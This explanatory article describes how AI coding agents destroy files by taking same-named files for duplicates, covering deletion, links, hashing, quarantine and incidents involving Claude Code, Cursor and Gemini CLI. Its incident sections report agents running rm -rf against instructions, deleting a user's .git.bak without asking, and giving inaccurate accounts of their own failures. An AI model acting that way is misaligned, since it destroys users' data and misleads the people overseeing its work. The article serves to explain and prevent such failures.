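# Data loss when AI agents mistake files with the same name for duplicates

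## How agents change files and what makes two files duplicates

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a file editor or a command line. An agent that can write to a file system can also destroy data there, and it sometimes does so because it assumes that files with the same name have the same contents. Suppose a consultant keeps one folder per client, and the folders for two clients, Harlow and Meyer, each hold a report.docx. The consultant runs low on disk space and asks an agent to remove duplicates. The agent lists the files, finds report.docx twice, deletes the one in the Meyer folder and says it has removed a duplicate. But the two reports had different contents, and there was no other copy of the Meyer report.

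Every program in this case worked as designed. The listing was accurate, and the delete command removed exactly the file at the path it received (a path is a file's full address, made of its folders and its name). The agent mistakenly assumed that files with the same name were the same file, and no program on the machine checks that assumption.

### The agent's cycle

The model cannot read or change files by itself. It produces text, which can include tool calls, or structured requests to do things such as read a file or run a command. A separate program, the harness, carries out each request on the user's machine and returns the result to the model. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, works this way, and Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes the steps. The harness sends the model the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and the conversation so far. The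 model replies with text, tool calls, or both. The harness runs any calls and sends back the results, which the model uses to produce its next reply. This repeats until the model gives a reply with no tool call, which is the final answer.

The consultant's task takes three passes. In the first, the model requests a list of all Word files and gets back their paths. In the second, it requests the deletion of the Meyer report and gets back confirmation that the command succeeded. In the third, it writes its closing message. Real sessions can run to hundreds of passes, according to Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The harness may also ask the user for approval before running a call.

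The model's only information about the disk is what the results contain. Here they contained two paths and no text from either report. The deletion added almost nothing to that. The standard delete command on Linux is rm, from the free-software project GNU, and according to GNU's *rm* manual page an exit status of zero indicates success. This means the removal worked, whether or not the file was a duplicate. The model could have opened both reports before it acted, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists verifying results as one of three phases of a task, along with gathering context and taking action. But the model decides what each step requires, so a check happens only if the model requests one.

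A harness lets an agent work with files through built-in tools or a shell tool. The built-in tools cover a fixed set of common operations such as reading, writing, editing and searching. The harness's own code performs these operations, so it can check each path against a policy before allowing the call, refusing it or asking the user. The shell tool accepts any command as text and passes it to the command line. The command may be rm or a script that the agent has just written, and it runs with the user's permissions, so the agent can do anything the user could do from the command line. Cleanups rely on the shell because the built-in tools don't cover every operation. Of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, only Cursor, a code editor with an agent inside it, has a built-in tool named for deleting files.

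The policies on built-in tools do not apply to shell commands, so most harnesses check the text of a command against a list of patterns. This is unreliable because the same effect can be written in different ways. A filter that blocks rm, for example, does not block a Python script that calls os.remove. A human or automatic reviewer would also have had little reason to stop the deletion of the Meyer report, since the user had asked for deletions and the command looked like one of them.

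Whether the user can undo a change also depends on how the agent made it. Claude Code saves a file's contents before its editing tools change it, and the user can later rewind to that version. Anthropic states that this does not cover files changed by shell commands. The user can therefore rewind an edit that garbles the Meyer report, but not an rm command that deletes it.

### Four meanings of "the same file"

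To a file system, a file is a sequence of bytes with a number attached. On Unix-like systems, which include Linux and macOS, this is the inode number. A folder is a list that pairs names with numbers, as Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2021), in the textbook chapter *Interlude*, explain. The name, then, belongs to the folder's list, and the bytes belong to the stored object behind the number. (Windows differs in the details, but the distinctions hold there as well.) The consultant's disk might look like this, where "current" is a shortcut folder that leads to /clients/meyer:

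```
number   path                            contents
1041     /clients/harlow/report.docx     Harlow report
1187     /clients/meyer/report.docx      Meyer report
1203     /archive/harlow-2025.docx       Harlow report
1041     /desk/harlow.docx               Harlow report
1187     /desk/current/report.docx       Meyer report
```

People might call almost any two of these "the same file" and mean different things by it.

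Two different files can have the same name if they are in different folders, as with /clients/harlow/report.docx and /clients/meyer/report.docx. This is possible because of how the file system looks up a path. To find the Meyer report, it starts at the top folder and looks up "clients" in that folder's list, then "meyer" in the list for "clients", and finally "report.docx" in the list for "meyer". Each lookup must give one answer, so a folder can contain the name report.docx only once. The search doesn't use the list for "harlow", so the same name can also be used there. Short names such as report.docx or README recur all over a disk because people can tell the files apart by their folders. A shared ending is also weak evidence that two files are alike, because endings are a convention and the system does not usually enforce that a file ending in .docx holds a Word document.

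Agents can confuse files that have the same name but are in different folders. In the forum post *2 files with same name confuses Agent*, a Cursor user complained that the agent mixed up README files and data tables from different folders, and sometimes changed a script in the top folder when the work was in a subfolder. The user suspected that the agent was searching by name alone, which fits the symptoms but is only a guess.

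Two mentions of an absolute path, such as /clients/meyer/report.docx, refer to the same entry if nobody has changed anything in between, but the contents at that path can change from one tool call to the next. A relative path is even less reliable because it depends on the folder the command runs in. The same command to delete "report.docx" deletes the Harlow report in one folder and the Meyer report in another.

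Two separately stored files are duplicates in the proper sense if they contain the same bytes, even if their names differ. For example, /clients/harlow/report.docx and /archive/harlow-2025.docx have identical contents. A program can confirm this by comparing the bytes or short codes computed from them, but a search by name would miss the pair. The archive copy is redundant only if the consultant can delete it without losing anything, and it may be there as a backup. Software projects also contain many duplicates that have to stay because some program expects to find a file at each path. Someone has to know what the copies are for to decide whether one is redundant, because comparing the bytes can't show this.

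Two file names can refer to the same stored object. For example, /clients/harlow/report.docx and /desk/harlow.docx have the same inode number, 1041, so the disk holds one report with two names. The second name is a hard link, and the file system doesn't distinguish it from the original name.

The shortcut folder works differently. It is a link, an entry that looks like a file or folder but points to another location. Unix-like systems call this a symbolic link, and a Windows junction does the same job for folders. In Stanford's lecture notes *Directories and Links*, b is a link inside folder a that points to e/f, so /a/b/c and /a/e/f/c are the same file. A folder link gives a second path to everything beneath it, although none of the files there is a link. An agent that inspects /desk/current/report.docx therefore finds an ordinary Word document, because the link is the folder above it, /desk/current.

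### What deleting, moving and overwriting do on disk

Linux deletes a file with an operation called "unlink". According to the Linux man-pages entry *unlink(2)*, this operation removes a name from the file system. The system deletes the file itself and frees its space only if that was the last name and no running program still has the file open. Each stored object carries a count of its names. Two delete commands can therefore look alike and both succeed but have different results. If the agent deletes /desk/harlow.docx, the count for object 1041 drops from two to one and the Harlow report is still there. If it deletes /clients/meyer/report.docx, the count for object 1187 drops from one to zero and the report is gone, because the path through the shortcut folder does not add to the count.

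Deleting a symbolic link removes only the link, so the agent could delete /desk/current without losing any files in the folder it points to. But if the agent deletes /desk/current/report.docx, the system follows the link and removes the Meyer report from its real folder.

The `rmdir` command removes only empty folders, but this protection is easy to bypass. The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it, including all subfolders, and its "f" option, for "force", turns off all confirmation prompts.

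When a Mac user deletes a file in the Finder, the Finder moves it to the Trash, a hidden folder in the user's home directory, where it stays until the user empties the Trash. The command line has "no such safety net", according to Scripting OS X's *Terminal Primer* (2017), because rm unlinks the file immediately. Similarly, Ask Leo!'s *Why Aren’t Deleted Files Always Moved into the Recycle Bin?* says the Windows Recycle Bin is mainly a feature of File Explorer, and the Command Prompt does not use it. So a user who asks an agent to "delete" a file may expect it to go to the Trash, but the agent may unlink it instead. An agent can move files to the Trash or another holding folder, but it has to choose a command that does so.

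Microsoft's page for *del*, the Windows delete command, warns users who may want a file back that they cannot retrieve it after deleting it. GNU's page for *rm* is addressing people who want a file gone for good, and warns that its contents can usually be recovered. The warnings may seem to conflict, but both follow from how deletion works. According to the page for GNU's *shred*, a secure-deletion program, removing a file ordinarily takes away its folder entry and leaves the data where it was. Undelete programs can try to rebuild the file from that data as long as the system has not written something else there. On a busy disk that is nearly full, the space can be reused within seconds, and there is no way to know for sure. A consultant who is short of disk space therefore has a lower chance of recovering a file. Letting the agent carry on also lowers the chance, because the session itself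 writes to the disk. Claude Code, for example, saves every message and tool result to a file as it works.

Moving a file within one file system is the same operation as renaming it, and changes only the folder entries. To move a file between two disks, a program has to copy the bytes and then delete the original. If a file already exists at the new path, the Linux rename operation replaces it in a single step, with no warning. Linux man-pages' *rename(2)* documents a flag that makes the operation fail instead, but the calling program has to set it. In Claude Code's "accept edits" permission mode, the agent may run mv, the command for moving files, without asking the user. A move can therefore replace a file without the user's approval and without leaving a saved version.

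Overwriting a file means replacing its contents, or putting another file at its path, so that the old contents are lost. A program can replace the contents by opening the existing file and cutting it to zero bytes before writing, as the shell does when a command sends its output to a file with ">". The stored object remains, and every hard link to it now shows the new contents. Moving another file to the path puts a different stored object there, and the old one survives if it has another name. In both cases the folder still lists a file with the same name. An agent that checks its work by listing names will see the name it expects, which makes an overwrite harder to notice than a deletion. Overwriting and similar damage by writing slightly outnumber deletions in the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

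### Three errors

Confusion about which file is which can destroy data in three different ways.

An agent can mistake different files for duplicates. In the case of the two reports, the files had the same name but different bytes, and the agent deleted one as surplus. Comparing their contents would have prevented the loss.

An agent can also give different files the same name. Suppose the consultant had asked for all client reports in a single folder, /all-reports. The agent moves the Harlow report there as report.docx, then moves the Meyer report to the same path, which overwrites the Harlow report. With forty clients, the agent loses thirty-nine reports even though all forty moves succeed. No step is a deletion, so neither an instruction never to delete anything nor a filter that blocks rm would have prevented the loss. The agent needed to check that the destination was free before each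 move, or at least count the files after the first few moves.

The last error is to mistake one file for two. Suppose an agent finds /clients/meyer/report.docx and /desk/current/report.docx, and both paths lead to the same stored file. The agent compares the contents, which match because it has read the same file twice. It then deletes the "copy" in /desk/current, and with it the only Meyer report. Comparing contents would have saved the report in the opening example, but here it wrongly suggests that deletion is safe. The agent needed to know whether the two paths lead to one file, which it could have learned by checking the inode numbers or resolving each path to its real location. Hard links are less dangerous, because deleting one name leaves the data under the other, although it frees no space.

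People lost files this way long before agents did. The rm manual describes a developer who builds software inside a throwaway folder and, for convenience, attaches the real /home, where users keep their files, at a second path inside it. The developer forgets about the attachment, deletes the throwaway folder with rm -rf, and loses everything under /home. The manual calls such attachments "not uncommon", and GNU provides an option that keeps rm from crossing into another file system. The option doesn't protect /home if it is on the same file system as the throwaway folder.

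### Backups, snapshots and sandboxes

A backup is a separate copy that the agent's actions cannot alter. Much of what people rely on doesn't meet this definition. An agent can alter a spare copy in the next folder and, usually, the history kept by Git, the version-control program that most software developers use. Git stores that history in a hidden folder inside the project, which an agent can delete or overwrite like any other folder. Git also doesn't record files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore.

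A snapshot is a record of a file system's state at one moment, to which the user can return it. Claude Code saves snapshots only of files that its editing tools changed during the session, and by default it deletes them after about 30 days. Restoring a snapshot skips any file that is a symbolic or hard link. Some file systems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can record entire folder trees, including changes made by shell commands. But rolling back a whole file system may also discard unrelated work the user has done since the snapshot.

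A sandbox is an environment that limits which files a command can reach. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex turn one on by default, though they may offer to rerun a command outside it if the command fails inside. In Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and the Copilot agent in VS Code, the user has to turn it on, and OpenCode has none. A sandbox protects only the files outside it. If the consultant had confined the agent to the client folders, the tax records elsewhere on the disk would have been safe, but the Meyer report would still be gone.

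## Duplicate cleanups that relied on file names

Only a few users have published accounts of agents deleting supposed duplicates, and none proves that the agent relied on matching file names. Most omit the command that caused the data loss. The accounts do show that a cleanup can fail even when the files are duplicates.

### The reported cases

The report that best fits this error concerns Claude Code. A user asked the agent to remove a folder only if it was empty, but the agent deleted it with `rm -rf` while it still had files in it. Zhong and colleagues list the case, issue 35093 on Claude Code's public bug tracker, and their one-line summary describes the files as "unique, not duplicates". That wording suggests that the agent had taken them for copies, but the summary doesn't include a reason. The agent may have relied on the names, found a similar folder elsewhere or simply guessed. If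 it had used `rmdir`, which removes only empty folders, the files would have survived whatever it believed about them.

A Cursor user lost files in March 2025, had the agent write a bug report and posted it on Cursor's forum as *Agent deleting files*. In the report, the agent says it "incorrectly identified files as duplicates", did not verify their contents and did not suggest a backup. Below it, the user gives a different account. The project had two sets of files in folders called app, one a backup of the other. The user wanted the agent to make sure that the app folder inside backend had the latest version of everything, so that the other could be deleted. The agent proposed a delete command, the user clicked to run it, and it deleted both.

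If the user is right, the files were duplicates or close to it, the user had planned to delete one set, and the mistake was in which files the command covered. Both folders were called app, so a command that selected folders by name, or one that used a relative path from the wrong place, could have caught both. This is speculation, because the post doesn't include the command. The agent's report doesn't help much either, since it gives two different locations for the backend folder. A model asked to explain its failure will list plausible causes, and misidentified duplicates would be among them whether or not they were the real cause. The user knew what the folders were for, so the user's version deserves more weight. There was no other backup. A day's work with $140 recovery software brought back some of the files.

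The third case sounds less relevant in the user's own account than in a later summary. Zhong and colleagues write that a Cursor user turned off delete protection, a setting meant to stop the agent from deleting files, so that it could clean up duplicates, and that the agent later deleted 90% of the project. They cite *Help needed asap!*, a forum thread started by Jonneal3. Jonneal3 saw the agent begin to delete the app and clicked stop, and Cursor shut down. After a restart, 90% of the app was gone, along with the chat history and the restore points. About a week of work had never been copied to a remote server.

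Another participant in the thread said the agent could have done this only if delete protection was off and auto-run, which lets commands run without the user's approval, was on. Jonneal3 replied that the agent needed to be able to delete files because "a ton of the time it duplicates files". So duplicates explain why the protection was off, but nothing in the thread shows that the agent was removing duplicates when it deleted the app. A second user reported the same kind of loss, and one participant said that auto-run had been off, so a bug in Cursor itself is possible. Zhong and colleagues' catalogue also includes a blog post about a Cursor project that lost 90% of its files with delete protection off. That case is easy to confuse with the one in the thread, but the catalogue's line on the blog post doesn't mention duplicates. It is unclear how much such a setting protects, since cleanup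 commands from Codex and Claude deleted whole home directories in July and August 2026.

Two more entries in the catalogue describe related incidents. A Gemini CLI user asked the agent to compare some JSON files and told it not to change other files. The agent then deleted the user's files whose names ended in "_new.json". In the other incident, Claude Code deleted years of teaching resources while reorganizing folders, when it should have archived the files that fit no category.

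### Photo libraries and cloud drives

There seems to be no public first-hand account of an agent deleting same-named photos or cloud files as duplicates, although photo libraries and cloud drives are full of repeated names and should be where this error does the most harm. Zhong and colleagues list one case in which Codex deleted personal photos over two days despite a rule that restricted deletions to the project folder, but the entry doesn't mention duplicates. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the error is rare. Most public reports come from programmers, who have bug trackers and whose programs stop working when a file disappears, while someone who loses one of two photos called IMG_0412.jpg may not look for it for years.

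The best-documented recent loss in a photo library happened in Lightroom Classic, Adobe's photo manager, without an AI agent. In June 2026 a new version had a view that groups duplicates into stacks. David (2026) described the problem on Adobe's forum in *P: Delete Rejected Photos in Duplicates view deletes all copies*. When a user marked one photo in a stack as rejected and then chose to delete the rejected photos, Lightroom deleted every photo in the view. David lost about 60 photos from the disk. In later tests the confirmation box showed the total number of photos, which would have been a warning, but David recalled that the first time it showed only the number of rejected ones, and so confirmed the deletion.

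Lightroom had matched the photos correctly. According to Adobe's *Find and manage duplicate photos*, it treats photos as duplicates only if they contain the same image data, regardless of their names. The loss happened in the next step, when the copy that should have been kept was also deleted. The Cursor user described the same problem in March 2025. Comparing the files' contents first would not have helped in either case, but testing the deletion on one pair and checking that one copy remained would have.

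People make the same mistakes by hand. A photographer in the forum thread *Anyone used AI, like Claude Code, to build Photo Management app* (2026) said they had accidentally deleted files only when trying to consolidate them, and was glad to have a backup service that keeps deleted files for a year.

A post on a Microsoft forum, *How to delete duplicate files in Google drive?*, mentions file name, size and content hash as possible criteria for identifying duplicates, but its script uses only the name. The script goes through every folder in the user's Drive, keeps the first file it finds with each name, and moves any later ones to the trash. It would leave only one of the consultant's client reports in place, because they are all called report.docx. The consultant could still find the others in the trash for a while.

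Khadka's *How to find and delete duplicate files in Google Drive* provides a more careful script, which works in a single folder and requires both name and size to match. Khadka tells readers that it does not check contents, but also shows them how to run it automatically on a schedule, when nobody is watching for mistakes. An agent asked to tidy a Drive would probably write its own script, and models learn from public text like these tutorials.

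Google Drive makes matters worse because it allows several files in one folder to have the same name, which an ordinary file system does not. Movebot's *Deduplication of files/folders* calls this a mess peculiar to Google and explains that Movebot renames such files before transferring them out of Drive. The sync program odrive instead shows only the most recent of the files that share a name in a folder, according to odrive's answer in the thread *Duplicates in google drive*. If Drive held three such files, an agent working in the synced folder would see only one and could not compare it with the other two.

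### Why names repeat

Most repeated file names come from machines and naming conventions. Digital cameras commonly name photos with a short prefix and four digits, such as IMG_0412.jpg. The counter restarts after 9999, so a photographer who has taken 30,000 pictures with one camera has about three of each number. A second camera of the same make starts its own series with the same prefix, and many cameras can reset the counter for each new memory card. The camera keeps the files apart in numbered folders, until the owner copies them all into one place.

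Software projects reuse certain file names because programs and people look for them. A README explains the folder it is in, and a web server by default sends index.html when a visitor asks for a folder. A project with fifty folders can have fifty of each, all with different contents. Accounting programs, banks and laboratory instruments export files under a default name such as report.pdf or statement.csv, with the month or customer recorded only in the folder name or inside the file. The Drive AI's *How Duplicate File Detection Works and Which Copy to Keep* gives the example of two folders that each have an invoice.pdf.

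File names don't reliably show whether successive versions are duplicates. Someone who saves a monthly budget in a new dated folder each time has twelve different files called budget.xlsx after a year. Files named draft.docx, draft_v2.docx and draft_final.docx can look like three copies of one document. The Drive AI points out that these are real versions, and that the owner has to decide which one is current. Browsers also name a second download "report (1).pdf", whether it is the same report again or next month's under the same default name.

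There seems to be no good measurement of how often files with the same name have the same contents. A summary on thenote.app, *24 of the 30 duplicate groups were not duplicates*, describes an audit of files with matching titles and reports an 80% error rate. That rate is not usable because the summary contradicts itself. It gives one group of empty files in one sentence and four in another.

### Why a model may go by the name

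A model can list thousands of short file paths with one command. Opening the files takes many more calls, and a long report or a photo takes up far more of the model's limited context window. Names are also usually a sensible clue, because people choose them to tell each other what is in a file. If the user has asked the agent to "remove the duplicate reports", the request implies that duplicates exist, and two files called report.docx look like what the user meant.

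The model can compare files without reading them. A program can compute a content hash, a short fixed-length code, from all the bytes of each file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Files with identical bytes always get the same hash, and files that differ at all get, for practical purposes, different ones. The agent can run one command over a whole folder and get back a line per file that is not much longer than the path alone.

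The remaining drawback is time, because the program has to read every byte. At 150 megabytes per second, 200 gigabytes of photos take about 22 minutes. Some harnesses may stop a command that runs that long, and an agent might then go back to comparing file names. On a cloud drive, the check can take almost no time because the service may already have the codes. According to The Drive AI, Google Drive stores one for every uploaded file, computed with an older method called MD5, but not for Google Docs, Sheets or Slides.

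### Six photos

The table shows six image files on one person's disk. The values are invented, and the last column gives only the first eight of the 64 characters.

| Path | Size in bytes | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| /2019/italy/IMG_0412.jpg | 4,218,604 | 9c1e07d2 |
| /2025/school/IMG_0412.jpg | 3,977,120 | 47ab93f0 |
| /prints/beach.jpg | 4,218,604 | 9c1e07d2 |
| /scans/album-1/scan001.tif | 26,099,742 | d305be61 |
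| /scans/album-2/scan001.tif | 26,099,742 | 81f7204c |
| /scans/best/grandmother.tif | 26,099,742 | d305be61 |

These files contain four different pictures. The owner copied the Italy photo to a folder for printing and named the copy beach.jpg. The first scan from album 1 also has a renamed copy, grandmother.tif. The school photo and the scan from album 2 have no copies.

Suppose an agent goes down the list and deletes every file whose name it has already seen. It deletes the school photo, because it has the same name as the Italy photo, and then the scan from album 2. These were the only two pictures without a copy. The two actual duplicates stay, because no other file shares their names.

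An agent that compared hashes would also delete two files, beach.jpg and grandmother.tif, without losing any pictures. It would free 30.3 megabytes, compared with 30.1 under the name rule. A user who checked the number of deleted files or the free space would find nothing odd about either result.

The damage also depends on the order of the list. If the agent had started from the bottom, it would have kept the scan from album 2 and the school photo, and deleted the scan from album 1 and the Italy photo. No pictures would have been lost, because both deleted pictures were also saved as grandmother.tif and beach.jpg. Starting from the top lost two pictures, so a successful trial on a few files is little evidence that the rule is safe.

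Requiring the size to match as well, as Khadka's script does, saves the school photo but not the scan from album 2. Two JPEG photos rarely have exactly the same size, because compression shrinks each picture by a different amount. The size of an uncompressed scan, however, doesn't depend on what is on the page. A scan of 2,480 by 3,508 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, always takes 26,099,520 bytes plus a short header. Files with fixed layouts, such as raw recordings of equal length or blank database files, have the same problem.

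### Comparing contents

A careful cleanup also starts with sizes, but only to rule out duplicates. Files of different sizes cannot have the same bytes, and the file system already records each size, so this step doesn't need to read the files' contents. In the example, it leaves the Italy photo and beach.jpg in one group and the three scans in another. The school photo is ruled out because no other file is the same size.

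The agent can then hash the beginning of each remaining file, perhaps the first 4,096 bytes. This is quick and separates most files of the same size, but it does not separate the scans. One row of pixels in them takes 7,440 bytes, so the first 4,096 contain the header and about half of the top row, which is white margin on every page. Files that match at this stage may still differ, so the agent has to hash them in full. The full hashes show that the scan from album 2 is different and that the other two match.

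SHA-256 can in principle give two different files the same code, which is called a collision. The code has 256 bits, so there are 2^256 possible codes. If the codes of different files behave like random numbers, any two such files have the same code with probability 1/2^256. Among n files there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The probability of at least one accidental collision is at most the number of pairs times 1/2^256, which is less than n²/2^257. For a million files, this bound is 10^12 divided by about 2.3 × 10^77, or roughly 4 × 10^-66.

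The bound holds only for the full code. An agent that cut each code to eight characters to keep its output short, as the table does, would compare only 32 bits, and a million different files would then produce about 116 false matches on average. MD5's 128 bits are ample protection against accidental matches, but researchers have known since 2004 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 code. That could matter for a folder of files from strangers, though it hardly matters for a family's photos.

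Comparing the files byte by byte as a last step is still useful because, although the hash is very unlikely to be wrong, the script around it could be. It might pair a hash with the wrong path, or a program might have changed one of the files since the agent hashed it. Google Docs have no stored MD5 hash, so if a script groups Drive files by that hash and treats a missing one as an empty value, it will report all the Google Docs as copies of one file. A direct comparison with a command such as `cmp`, run just before the agent removes anything, catches all of these errors except the one with Google Docs. The script should skip those, because they have no ordinary file to compare.

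The agent also has to check that the two paths lead to separately stored files. That check would have mattered in September 2026, when Claude Code deleted 48,218 files through linked folders.

### Duplicates that have to stay

Even if an agent correctly identifies two files as duplicates, neither is necessarily redundant, because a backup is a deliberate duplicate. If the agent's search includes an attached backup disk, it will find a duplicate of every file that has a backup. Deleting one file from each pair would free a lot of space but leave the user with a single copy of everything.

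File names can also mislead an agent during cleanup. In *agent deletes user's .git*, a bug report by kingarrrt, Gemini CLI was helping to repair a Git project. One subfolder had its own .git folder, with a complete history, where Git expected only a small file. The agent renamed this folder .git.bak and set up a new .git. The repair worked, but while cleaning up afterward, the agent took .git.bak for a temporary item from the session and deleted it with `rm -rf` without asking. The user lost their local history and recovered it only from a ZFS snapshot.

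Kingarrrt calls .git.bak a backup, and ".bak" is the usual ending for one, but the agent had made it by renaming the original, so there was never a second copy. The agent then deleted it as a leftover, destroying the only complete record of the user's local commits. Kingarrrt asked Google for a fixed rule against deleting files with endings such as .bak or .old unless the agent had created them as temporary files. Such a rule would probably have prevented this loss, but it still relies on names, and the agent had created the name .git.bak itself. The agent needed to know where the data came from, which it can track by recording each file move.

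Programs may also need identical files in several places. Many Python projects have dozens of empty files called `__init__.py`, each marking its folder as a package of code. They match in name, size and hash, so even a cleanup that checked all three would keep one and delete the rest, and parts of the project could stop working. Licence texts and copies of the same library in different programs' folders can also be identical but needed where they are. Replacing the copies with hard links would save space, but editing the file in place at one path would then change it at all the others.

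On a shared drive, copies of the same file may be shared with different people. Bonilla (2026), in *Removing Duplicate Files at Scale*, was trying to reduce storage in a large organization's Google Drive. Bonilla had clear enough reports of the duplicates, but asked other administrators whether anyone had managed to delete such files while preserving who could open them, and what to do when the copies had different permissions. Comparing hashes doesn't help with this, because permissions aren't part of a file's contents. One option would be to remove only duplicates that nobody else can open, and leave the rest for their owners.

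A copy on a second computer may also fail to protect a file if the two computers sync. In *Careful with Dropbox*, a programmer describes closing Dropbox on a Mac and then deleting a synced folder, believing this would affect only that machine. The Mac still passed on the deletions, and the other computers removed their copies too. Hundreds of gigabytes were deleted in seconds, though Dropbox's undelete function restored the files. An agent that deletes a local file because "there is another copy on the laptop" could delete both copies.

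### Files that are almost the same

Hashing finds only exact copies. If the owner of the six photos makes a smaller version of beach.jpg for a website, almost every byte changes, and the new hash is unrelated to the old one. The same happens if the owner crops the photo, brightens it or re-saves it in a way that looks identical.

Programs that look for such near-duplicates compare how the pictures look. In one simple method, the program shrinks each photo to a grayscale grid nine pixels wide and eight high. For each pair of neighboring pixels in a row, it records whether the left one is brighter, which gives 64 yes-or-no answers per photo. A resized copy gives nearly the same answers as the original, so the program counts how many answers differ between two photos and reports the pair if the count is below a limit. Choosing the limit takes judgment, because a strict one misses crops and a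 loose one matches different photos of the same scene, such as ten wedding shots taken in a row, only one of which shows everybody with their eyes open.

There is also no general rule for which near-duplicate to keep. The smaller file may be the one on the website, and the edited one may have taken an hour to make. Even established software makes choices its users don't expect. In the Apple forum thread *Photos app removes wrong duplicates. Can this be fixed?* (2025), a user explains that the Duplicates album in Apple's Photos mostly contains similar pictures, such as different crops or edits that the owner made on purpose. According to Apple's manual, Photos keeps the photo with the largest dimensions or size. When the user tested this with photos of equal dimensions but different compression, Photos kept the smaller file, which usually has less detail. This was one person's small test,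 but anyone can repeat it before merging a whole library.

Lightroom's definition falls between the two. It requires the same image data but ignores metadata and edits in the catalog, so two "duplicates" may have different captions, keywords or adjustments. Lightroom puts one photo on top of the stack as the original and lets the user choose another. An agent that removes the others without checking their metadata and edits could lose years of captions.

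### Quarantine

Since some of these judgments will be wrong, the agent should not delete files straight away. It can quarantine them in a holding folder for a set time instead. Some photo programs already offer this choice. According to Mylio's *Removing vs deleting similar images*, users of its photo manager can permanently delete the pictures they have checked, on the computer and every synced device, or remove them from the library by moving them to a separate folder for later review.

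For the six photos, the agent would first show the owner a list of the proposed changes and make none of them. Such a dry run would also have exposed the plan by which Cursor renamed 883 images to a single name in 2026. The list would pair each file with the copy that is to remain:

```
move to quarantine            keep
/prints/beach.jpg             /2019/italy/IMG_0412.jpg
/scans/best/grandmother.tif   /scans/album-1/scan001.tif
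```

The owner might object to the first line and want to keep both copies, because the print shop takes everything in /prints. An agent can't know that unless someone tells it.

The holding folder has to preserve the original folder structure. If the agent moved every rejected IMG_0412.jpg straight into /quarantine, each would overwrite the last. A beach.jpg from the prints folder would therefore go to /quarantine/prints/beach.jpg. The agent should also save the list with the full hashes, so that it or the user can later restore each file and confirm that it is unchanged. The holding folder should be outside any folder that an automatic cleanup empties, and the agent should not be able to empty it without the user.

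After the first move, the agent should check that the file has arrived and that the copy it intends to keep is still in place and can be opened. The cleanups of David's photos and the Cursor user's app folders both failed at this point.

Quarantining files frees no space while they stay on the same disk, so a consultant whose disk is full may be tempted to empty the folder at once instead of waiting a month. Moving the files to an external drive solves that, but the agent then has to compare the hash of each copy with that of the original before it deletes anything.

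## Gemini CLI, July 2025: files moved to a folder that did not exist

Moving files to a quarantine folder protects them only if they arrive there. In July 2025 Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, moved a user's files to a new folder that it wrongly believed existed. It could not find the folder afterward and told the user that the data was lost. The user later found the files in the top folder of the C: drive. News sites had reported that the files were permanently lost because the agent gave them all the same name, so that each overwrote the last. That apparently never happened, although the Windows rule behind the explanation is real and can destroy files.

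### The session

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the cybersecurity company Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI and Claude Code. He was not a developer and had made a separate folder on his desktop for the experiments. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), he asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was running in and to move its contents into a new one, which he wanted to call "anuraag_xyz project". The agent answered that it could not rename its own working folder, and proposed to create the new folder first and then move the files. It ran two commands, which programmers later picked apart in a Hacker News thread that the site frontpage has copied:

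```
mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The two dots stand for the folder above the current one, so the new folder should have appeared on the desktop, next to the old one. The agent treated the first command as successful and ran the second. It then listed the contents of the old folder. The files were gone, but the subfolders were still there because `move *` moves only files. The agent moved the subfolders separately and, once the old folder was empty, reported that this part of the job was complete.

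Gupta saw no new folder on the desktop and asked the agent to undo the moves. It searched several times and found nothing. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* reproduces the agent's closing apology from a Mashable report. In the apology, the agent says that mkdir "likely failed silently" and that it has lost the data. The agent also told Gupta that it could not search outside the project folder, but its shell commands had just sent the files out of that folder, so a shell command could also have looked for them there.

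### When a move becomes a rename

In a published analysis of the failure, Gupta wrote that mkdir had failed to create the new folder, so Windows renamed each file to "anuraag_xyz project" instead of moving it. Each file replaced the one before, leaving only the last.

The Windows move command can move or rename a file, depending on the destination. If the destination is an existing folder, the file goes into it and keeps its name. Otherwise, the command renames the file, as the short command guide tldr's *move* explains. So if the folder is missing because of a typo or a failed mkdir, the file is given the name intended for the folder.

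Suppose a desktop folder called tests contains three files, and a batch script (a text file of commands that Windows runs in order) tries to move them one at a time to a folder called project that does not exist.

| Command | Left in tests | Result on the desktop |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | a.txt, b.txt, c.txt | nothing called project |
| `move a.txt ..\project` | b.txt, c.txt | a file called project, with the contents of a.txt |
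| `move b.txt ..\project` | c.txt | a file called project, with the contents of b.txt |
| `move c.txt ..\project` | nothing | a file called project, with the contents of c.txt |

The first command renames a.txt without losing any data. The second destroys that file, and the third destroys b.txt. All three commands succeed, and the tests folder ends up empty, as it would after a proper move. A faulty script can cause the same kind of loss without a missing folder, as it did with Cursor's 883 images.

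The example needs a batch script because `move` normally prompts before it overwrites a file. According to Microsoft's page for the command, it doesn't prompt inside a batch script or when the command includes the option `/y`, which the COPYCMD setting can also switch on in advance. An earlier version of Gemini CLI's documentation says that it ran Windows commands through `cmd.exe /c`, which starts the command interpreter for a single command. Microsoft's page doesn't specify whether `move` prompts in that mode.

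Gupta cited the same page as his source for the rename rule, but several people in the thread noticed that it does not mention missing folders. They also disputed that the rule applied to the agent's command. Two of them wrote that `move *` with a missing destination stops with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". A third wrote that Windows creates the missing folder and moves the files into it. These accounts conflict, but neither would result in lost files. The overwriting in the table requires a separate command for each file, but the agent used one command for all of them.

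A backslash at the end of the destination makes the command safer. When one participant in the thread tried to move a file to a missing folder with `..\1\` as the destination, Windows returned a path-not-found error and moved nothing. Linux has the same problem with single files, but its mv command gives an error when moving several files at once unless the destination is an existing folder. With the -t option, mv always treats the destination as a folder.

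### Where the files went

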